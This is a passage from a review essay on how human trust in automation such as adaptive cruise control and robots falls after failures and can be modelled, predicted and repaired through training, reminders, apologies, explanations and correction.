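Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as something closer to a weighted count of good and bad experiences. They represent it with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, and use the mean of the distribution as the predicted rating:

trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before first use. Biswas and colleagues' benchmark for updating an estimate of reliability is the special case in which both weights are 1.

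In this invented example, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3:

| Point in time | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After 4 successes | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

A second failure at this point would lower trust only to 0.71. The drop is about half the size of the first because the person now has more experience to weigh against the failure, which is why trust stabilises in the model.

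The number of successes needed to restore trust after a failure is (w_f/w_s) × T/(1 − T), where T is trust before the failure. With these weights, someone who started at 0.50 needs 3 successes, someone at 0.80 needs 12 and someone at 0.96 needs 72. People who trust a system most therefore take longest to regain their old level of trust, even if they weigh the evidence as others do.

If the system's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

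r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, modelled trust in a system that works 90% of the time comes to 0.75. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because trust and reliability are measured in different units.

### Thin and well-supported beliefs

The sum of α and β represents how much evidence a person's trust rests on, or feels as if it rests on. Two people can have the same trust with very different sums. One may have seen an advertisement for ACC, while the other has used it for a year:

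| Belief | α | β | Trust before | After one failure | Successes to reach 0.90 | Successes to reach 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly supported | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 26 | 72 |
| Well supported | 24 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 12 | 72 |

The first person's trust falls five times as far, but both people need 72 successes to recover fully. A researcher would find a large difference if they compared the two people's trust soon after the failure, but none if they compared only how long full recovery took.

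This example shows how overestimating a system could cause a steep loss of trust, but it doesn't prove that this happens, because the numbers were chosen to show the effect. Trust would fall by the same amount, from 0.96 to 0.44, if the well-supported driver gave a failure a weight of 30 instead of 3. That driver would resemble the all-or-none thinkers in Merritt and colleagues' study. One rating after the failure can't distinguish the two explanations, but they differ in how long recovery takes. The driver with the weight of 30 would need 720 successes to return to 0.96. Asking people beforehand what they would believe after a single error, as Biswas and colleagues did, would help to show how firm their belief is, though their answers would also reflect how heavily they weigh errors.

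Some models make assumptions about expectations that don't suit people who overestimate a system. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes software for testing trust calibration, tracks uncertainty separately from trust and starts it at 0.5 for people with low initial trust and 0.15 for those with high initial trust. It would therefore treat a newcomer who believes the advertising as someone with a firm belief. In a model by Akash and colleagues, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, trust moves towards recent experience, an average of past trust and an expectation that stays fixed during a session. An inflated expectation would keep pulling trust back up after each failure. In the three-description experiment, however, trust kept falling in the group given the idealised description.

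### Predicting one person's ratings

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on data from 39 people who each did 100 trials with threat-detecting drones. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For each person, the researchers estimated typical parameters from the other 38, adjusted them to the person's first ten ratings and then used one new rating every ten trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). For most people, a failure had a larger estimated weight than a success, which is better evidence for negativity bias than the size of the falls alone.

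The advantage over Optimo is partly due to the test leaving out the person's interventions, which Optimo normally also uses. Guo and Yang did this so that all three models had the same information. They did not include the simplest baseline, which predicts that trust will stay at its last reported value. That baseline could be hard to beat because people often leave their ratings unchanged.

The accuracy also depends on how often people rate their trust. The error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. A carmaker could hardly ask drivers to rate their trust every few minutes, so errors in ordinary use would probably be larger.

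The order of events can matter too. The Beta model ignores it, since a failure followed by 20 successes gives the same α and β as 20 successes followed by a failure. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a grid for unusual circles alongside software agents, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles they had found. A time-series model moderately improved predictions of the next trust rating. It performed better for participants whose agents' capability varied from trial to trial than for those who saw the same capability for 21 trials in a row.

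### Types of user

A separate model for each person requires many ratings, so several teams have instead grouped people whose trust changes in similar ways.

Guo and Yang grouped people by their average trust and by how badly the Beta model predicted their trust ratings, and found three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" responds to the automation's performance and then settles, that of "oscillators" fluctuates widely, and "disbelievers" always report low trust. Because the first type is defined partly by how well the model predicts it, its existence is not independent evidence for the model.

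Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a similar division among 70 students in a driving simulator, who rated their trust every 25 seconds. The car gave some students false alarms and missed hazards for others. The researchers classified 31 students as believers, 23 as oscillators and 16 as disbelievers. The oscillators began with the highest trust, both in automation generally and in the car, but their trust then rose and fell with their most recent experiences. Believers started with less trust, and it tended to rise.

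One might expect this if the oscillators' high trust had little basis. But the grouping used 48 measures, including personality, emotions and how well the car performed, so the types may partly reflect which errors people happened to see.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* found a different pattern among people who start with high trust. Participants watched a recorded automated drive through ten junctions, and the car braked late and hard at some of them. The "confident" group started with higher trust than the "skeptical" group, lost it more slowly and had higher trust during recovery. Some people with high initial trust reported good experience with such systems, so their trust may have been well founded. A separate model for each group predicted trust better than a single model for everyone.

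A 2025 model produced similar groups, but the evidence that grouping improves predictions is weaker. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Their model uses one linear equation when the robots do better than expected and another when they do worse, so trust can fall faster than it rises. They classified 59.2% of participants as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8.2% as optimistic. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group is very small.

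The researchers fitted the models to one session and tested them on the next. Each group model had a smaller maximum error for any participant than the model for everyone, and the pessimistic and optimistic models also had smaller maximum errors than the individual models. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models overfitted the first session, which may be true. But the largest error among 4 or 16 people tends to be smaller than the largest among 51, whichever model is better, so a fairer test would compare the models on the same people. The pessimistic group's equations also have negative coefficients for performance, so they predict less trust when performance improves. This makes it doubtful that they describe how these people respond.

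### Predicting trust in AI advice

In the experiment with confidently wrong AI answers, Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict each participant's next decision and bet. They tested the models on participants whose data they had not used for fitting:

| Model | Correctly predicts whether the person agrees with the AI | Average error in predicted bet |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 69.2% | 3.2 cents |
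| Random forest, AI's stated confidence only | 81.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Linear or logistic regression, with history | 82.0% | 2.1 cents |
| Random forest, with history | 82.8% | 2.0 cents |
| Multilayer perceptron, with history | 82.9% | 1.9 cents |
| Recurrent network | 85.0% | 1.8 cents |

A random forest combines many decision trees, and a multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network. A recurrent network carries information forward from one step to the next, so it can track when an important error occurred instead of using only averages of past behaviour. This network did best on both measures, but for bets, most of the improvement came from including any history, which reduced the random forest's error from 2.9 to 2.0 cents. The test set came from only about 18 people, too few to be sure of differences of a tenth of a cent.

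The most useful information for predicting a bet was the person's average bet so far. This supports the idea that trust is continuous, but some people bet more than others throughout, so a good prediction may do little to explain why trust changed.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a simple rule for updating trust, which runs from −1 to 1. After each answer, trust moves a fixed share of the way towards the AI's stated confidence if the answer was right, or towards minus that confidence if it was wrong. For the ordinary questions in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, trust would stay around 0.34. Confidently wrong answers would pull it towards −0.85, and right answers with low confidence towards 0.25. The bets in the experiment also fell a lot in the first case and a little in the second. But the rule predicts that trust will return to 0.34 once the AI behaves normally again, whereas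 the bets stayed low for the remaining 45 questions.

### Dips, lasting declines and unnoticed improvement

Experiments have found trust that dips briefly, trust that stays low and trust that fails to rise when a system improves. Neither of the two main models produces all three without help:

| Pattern | Lee and Moray's equation | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary dip | Yes | Yes, but recovery is slow unless old evidence fades |
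| Lasting decline | Only while faults continue, or if the person stops using the system | Yes, if trust starts above its long-run level or the person stops using the system |
| No rise despite improvement | Only if people don't notice the improvement | A net fall, but trust should rise again later unless people don't notice the improvement |

In Kraus and colleagues' first study, one faultless manoeuvre restored the trust lost after a malfunction. Lee and Moray's equation comes close, since five sixths of the loss disappears on the next trial. The Beta model fits less easily. Trust was 0.78 before the malfunction, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single success could restore it only if a failure weighed less than a third as much as a success, which is the reverse of negativity bias. One solution is to count an overtaking manoeuvre as many successes, because the car does many things correctly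 during it.

Another solution is to reduce α and β by a fixed percentage before each update, so that old evidence fades. Trust then recovers faster, but the model loses much of its stabilisation because a long record of success no longer accumulates. The spacecraft experiment suggests that this may be realistic.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of a delivery robot, also casts doubt on stabilisation over short periods. The average trust of its 30 participants rose from 65.3 to 76.5 out of 100 after a success, fell to 57.0 after a failure and returned to 65.6 after the robot apologised. In the second task, it reached 74.2 after a success and fell to 54.1 after a failure. If we fit the Beta model to the first task and count the apology as about one success, it predicts a fall of 10 points after the second failure, but the actual fall was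 20. The tasks differed, and averages can hide differences between people, but there was no sign that the second failure reduced trust less than the first.

One possible cause of lasting decline is that trust starts too high. If a driver starts at 0.96 and ACC handles 90% of situations, the Beta model with a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures predicts a steady decline towards 0.75. A driver who starts at 0.60 would rise towards the same level. This could explain why trust fell with the idealised description and rose with the correct one. It does not explain Beggiato's conclusion that an idealised description leaves people with less trust in the end. To explain that, the model would have to give failures less weight when people know about them in advance.

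Trust can also stay low because the driver stops using the system. Suppose trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62, as in the first Beta example, and drivers use ACC only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. A driver with a self-confidence of 0.50 keeps ACC on and regains the lost trust after 12 successful uses. A driver with a self-confidence of 0.70 switches it off, sees no more successes and stays at 0.62. Only the second driver shows learned mistrust, even though both lost the same amount of trust and weigh evidence in the same way.

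Raeth and Reising limited recovery directly by adding a ceiling on trust to Lee and Moray's equation. The ceiling falls with danger, faults and poor performance. They tested the model only in computer simulations of a combat mission, where trust eventually returned to 90% even after seven faults, as more time passed since the faults. A permanent loss would require the ceiling to stay low. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) instead treats trust as a hidden state that changes with certain probabilities after each event. The model's estimates corresponded to people's own trust ratings, and people were more likely to let the robot work alone when estimated trust was high. Such a model can produce a lasting decline if the probability of leaving a low-trust state is small.

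The hardest pattern to explain comes from Rittenberg and colleagues, who found that trust fell although the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant reliability. If we apply it anyway, starting from α = 8 and β = 2 with weights of 1 and 3, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.33 after about 60 trials, then climbs to 0.51 by trial 300. The model can therefore produce a net fall, but only one that includes a long recovery. To keep trust down, we have to assume people missed the improvement, which is plausible because they received no feedback.

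In Holland and Neyedli's later experiment, even with feedback, the group that began with a perfect aid reported higher trust at the end than the group that finished with one. Both aids made about the same number of errors over the whole session, so the Beta model predicts equal trust. Lee and Moray's equation gives recent events more weight, so it predicts higher trust in the group that finished with the perfect aid. If the difference is real (the statistical evidence for it was weaker than reported), either early experience must count for more than later experience, or people must stop paying attention once they have made up their minds. Researchers could test these explanations by asking participants near the end how many of the last 20 recommendations were right. Participants who had stopped paying attention wouldn't know, while those who were still paying attention but gave more weight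 to early experience would answer correctly and their trust would stay the same.

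## Preventing lasting mistrust and repairing trust

If the motorway driver learned from the near miss only that ACC won't brake for a stationary car when travelling at 110 km/h, the driver's trust doesn't need repair. If the driver also switches ACC off in slow queues, where it works well, a carmaker has good reason to try to win back some trust. The aim is for drivers' trust to match how well the system works in each situation, which sometimes means not trying to restore lost trust.

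Research on trust repair often aims simply to raise trust. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines repair as an act by which an autonomous system tries to raise a person's trust after lowering it. By that definition, a message that persuades the driver to rely on ACC at 110 km/h again is a success. Some researchers use "trust dampening" for efforts to lower trust, such as explaining a system's limits so that people don't trust it too much.

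### Practising before first use

Drivers in the three-description experiment who knew ACC's limits in advance did not lose trust when they encountered those limits. An accurate description is therefore an obvious place to start, but people have to read and remember it. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, point out that manuals mostly cover basic operation and that reading teaches facts better than skills. What buyers learn at a dealership depends heavily on who serves them.

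The researchers compared four groups of 21 people. One group had no preparation. The other three took a one-hour tour that covered the car's sensors, its limits, the driver's role, and how to take back control. The video group watched the tour on a monitor. The two virtual-reality (VR) groups wore a headset and practised taking over, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

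All 84 participants then used a simulated car that drove itself while they watched a nature series. In each of three blocks, the car prompted them to take over once for a blocked lane and once for a planned exit, with ten seconds' notice. They answered Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire after each block.

| Preparation | Knowledge test before driving | Time to take over at first blocked lane | Trust after first block | Trust after third block |
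|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.63 s | 3.73 | 5.18 |
| Video | 46% | 3.72 s | 4.13 | 5.39 |
| VR, game controller | 63% | 2.94 s | Higher than with no tour | No significant change |
| VR, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.83 s | Higher than with no tour | No significant change |

By the third block, trust no longer differed significantly between the groups. Takeover times had already converged at the second blocked lane. People without a tour therefore caught up quickly, but they had to learn in the car, which matters if the first failure is dangerous. At 110 km/h, a car travels 55 metres in the 1.8 seconds that separated the slowest and fastest groups.

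The study is weaker evidence about preventing mistrust. In what Ebnali and colleagues call "failures", the car detected each problem and asked the driver to take over, whereas ACC gave the motorway driver no warning. Trust rose over the three blocks even in the group with no tour, so the practice had no lasting loss of trust to prevent. The researchers acknowledge that participants came to expect the takeover requests.

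They also describe the steady trust of the VR groups as better calibrated. However, they had no measure of how much trust the car deserved, and they took no rating before the first requests. The VR groups may simply have liked the car more from the start. And because only the people with headsets practised, we can't tell whether the headset or the practice made the difference. (The headset had a cost too, since 43% of those who used it with a wheel and pedals reported moderate or severe disorientation.)

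To prepare drivers for a failure like the near miss, a trainer would have to stage one in a simulator without warning them. ACC would keep driving towards a stationary car, the trainer would explain why, and the driver would then use ACC in a queue and see that it still worked there. The informed participants in Kraus and colleagues' second study received a similar mix of explanation and practice, and their trust hardly dipped, though the groups were small.

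### Reminders of limits not yet met

Drivers tend to forget automation limits they have never encountered, even if they learned them well at first. In *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato suggests that cars periodically remind drivers of these limits on the dashboard display and give most explanations early, when drivers learn fastest. Ebnali and colleagues suggest refresher training because critical takeovers are too rare to keep drivers in practice. Neither study tested whether reminders or refresher training work.

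Repeated warnings about rare problems may stop influencing drivers. In the three-description experiment, warnings about problems that never occurred had lost much of their effect on drivers' behaviour by the second drive. Those warnings were false, but a driver can't tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare event until the event happens. A driver who reads "ACC may not stop for stationary vehicles" every morning for a year, and never encounters one at high speed, has much the same experience as the drivers in that experiment and may end up dismissing every message from the car, including urgent ones.

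Beggiato still favours giving drivers more information, because the extra warnings did no lasting harm to trust. But drivers can ignore a car's warnings even if they trust the car as much as before.

Drivers might tolerate a reminder for longer if it appeared only when it applied. The V60 could show a reminder about stationary vehicles the first time each month that a driver sets ACC above 70 km/h, and not show it in town. Covering only a few limits that are both rare and dangerous would also help, since nobody will read several dozen reminders in rotation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new owners to get no reminders, monthly reminders or reminders tied to speed. After six months, they could ask the owners what ACC does at 110 km/h and measure how early they brake for a stationary car in a simulator.

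### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a failure, a system can respond in several ways. These invented messages show what each would tell the motorway driver:

| Response | Possible message or action | What the driver learns about ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry for not braking." | Nothing new |
| Explanation | "Above 70 km/h, ACC does not brake for stationary vehicles." | Where the limit lies |
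| Promise | "This will not happen again." | Something false, unless the carmaker changes the system |
| Denial | "ACC was not at fault." | That it worked as designed, but not what the design leaves out |
| Correction | An update makes ACC brake for stationary vehicles at higher speeds | That it can now do more |

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. On average, messages meant to repair trust in a robot had a statistically significant but very small effect compared with no repair, and Esterwood considers the effect too small to be useful in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best.

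The messages may help even less when the failures continue. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. The first three restored the impression that the robot meant well, but none restored people's view of its ability, and denials did worst. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. Participants were also right to doubt the ability of a robot that kept making mistakes, so it's unclear whether a better message should have changed their minds.

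Promises are risky for the same reason. In one experiment, a promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation did. But Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) found in *Robot Broken Promise?* that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. ACC with a fixed limit would break such a promise the next time it approached a stationary car at speed.

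The content of an explanation also affects how much trust it repairs. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route. The first explanation repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while the second repaired only perceived ability. A carmaker could describe the limit on stationary cars as something the sensors miss or as a decision by its engineers. If it was the engineers' decision, saying so may win back less trust than blaming the sensors.

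### An apology with a sad face

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the December 2025 delivery-robot study, shows that a robot's apology has limited effects. Thirty students at Virginia Tech built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot, which fetched bricks in one task and counted them in the other. After each failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

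After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Ratings changed by less than a point after a short pause for reflection.

Every participant received the apology, so we don't know how much trust would have recovered without it. People may calm down between ratings, or give a higher second rating because the robot's request makes it obvious what the researchers hope for.

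After the failed delivery, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is fairly reassuring, because it suggests that people mostly liked the robot better without forgetting that it had failed. But even the partial recovery in competence ratings had little justification, because the robot had done nothing since its failure to show that it was more reliable.

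Trust ratings might understate how much participants' willingness to use the robot fell. After one failure, 90% of the 30 participants would have given it another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after two, a drop of eight people. The trust rating was less than 4 points lower after the second apology than after the first.

The apology also seemed to affect people differently. Among the 12 youngest participants, trust recovered but soon faded. Among the five with the most negative attitudes towards robots, trust fell further after the first apology, and several pessimists said that on a construction site they would prefer immediate action. These groups were so small that the differences only suggest topics for further research.

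### Robots that notice and correct their errors

Correction has an advantage over the other responses because it can make the system more capable. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested correction with 54 people, who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed on the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and continued as if it held a piece.

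Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each kind once. The robot also reacted in a different way each time:

- With no awareness, it carried on without comment.
- With partial awareness, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to fix it if necessary.
- With full awareness, it described the error and apologised. If it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

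Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. For misplaced and missed pieces, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure (p < 0.001 for both levels of awareness). People whose robot did not react often said they hadn't known whether to help. When the robot froze, acknowledgement made no significant difference, perhaps because some people took the pause for ordinary processing time.

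Full awareness did not do significantly better than partial awareness. Correction may still help, since the estimates slightly favoured it and the study was small. Both reactions also included an apology, so the design can't separate the effect of apologising from that of noticing the error. Some of the extra trust was deserved, because a robot that detects its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, even if a person has to fix them.

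Tabatabaei and colleagues also conclude that varied failures do more damage than repeated identical ones, but their evidence is limited to perceived intelligence. It was lower after a second failure that differed from the first (p < 0.05), though this difference was gone by the third failure. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups at any point (p = 0.36 overall). The idea is plausible, because several kinds of failure suggest a wider problem than one recurring fault. A driver could see repeated trouble with stationary cars as a single limit, but consider the whole system unreliable if it also had trouble with motorcycles and rain.

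Other work supports repairing trust through action rather than words. The same paper's review describes an experiment in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than those that waited for approval. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence in an online task with repeated failures. Compensation worked best, raising both trust and willingness to work with the robot again.

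But an error can still lower trust even when it is corrected. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a human adviser, sometimes backed up by an AI checker. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but the adviser's errors still lowered trust in the adviser, and people did not trust the AI more for having caught them. If a car's separate emergency braking system saves the motorway driver, the driver might likewise trust ACC less without trusting the braking system much more.

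### Judging whether a repair has worked

A rise in trust is not enough to show that a repair has worked. Suppose researchers ask the motorway driver how often out of 100 ACC would respond correctly in two situations. In this invented example, they do so before the near miss, just after it, and then after either an apology or an explanation:

| | Slowing with traffic in a queue | Braking for a stationary car at 110 km/h | Average |
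|---|---|---|---|
| What ACC does | 98 | 0 | 49 |
| Driver's estimate before the near miss | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Just after it | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After an apology | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| After an accurate explanation | 92 | 2 | 47 |

The apology raises average trust by 22.5 points and the explanation raises it by 7, so the apology would look better in a study that measured trust with one overall question. But the apology moves the driver's estimate for stationary cars 30 points further from the truth, while the explanation brings both estimates close to it.

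Dzindolet and colleagues found that explanations can also raise trust in a system when it isn't warranted. A repair that raises trust equally in good and poor systems doesn't help people decide when to rely on them.

Restoring trust in a robot that is still unreliable is most worrying where a second failure could be dangerous. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated evacuation in which more people followed a robot that had previously made a mistake if it tried to repair trust during the emergency rather than straight after the mistake. By the usual definition, the later attempt was the better repair, but in a real fire it would be an improvement only if the robot could now lead people to the exit. People who trust readily may be especially at risk, since *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found them more receptive to apologies.

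Behaviour is a useful check on ratings. After a good repair, the motorway driver would use ACC in queues again but cover the brake when approaching stopped traffic at speed. Statements about future use are weaker evidence, because people don't always do what they say they will. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, users mentioned using AI differently in future in about 15% of their comments on hallucinations, and made their trust conditional on its later performance in 20%.

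Researchers also need a group that receives no trust repair, because trust can recover without it. In the Ulm simulator, trust recovered after a single faultless manoeuvre, so an apology just before that manoeuvre would have looked very effective even if it had no effect.

A pause for reflection as short as the one in the delivery-robot study cannot show whether recovered trust will last. A better test would randomly assign drivers to receive either an explanation or no explanation after a simulated near miss, then record their use of ACC on ordinary roads for several weeks. Even if both groups were using ACC equally by the end, the explanation might still have been worthwhile, provided it got drivers back to using ACC in queues sooner and they still braked early for stationary cars.
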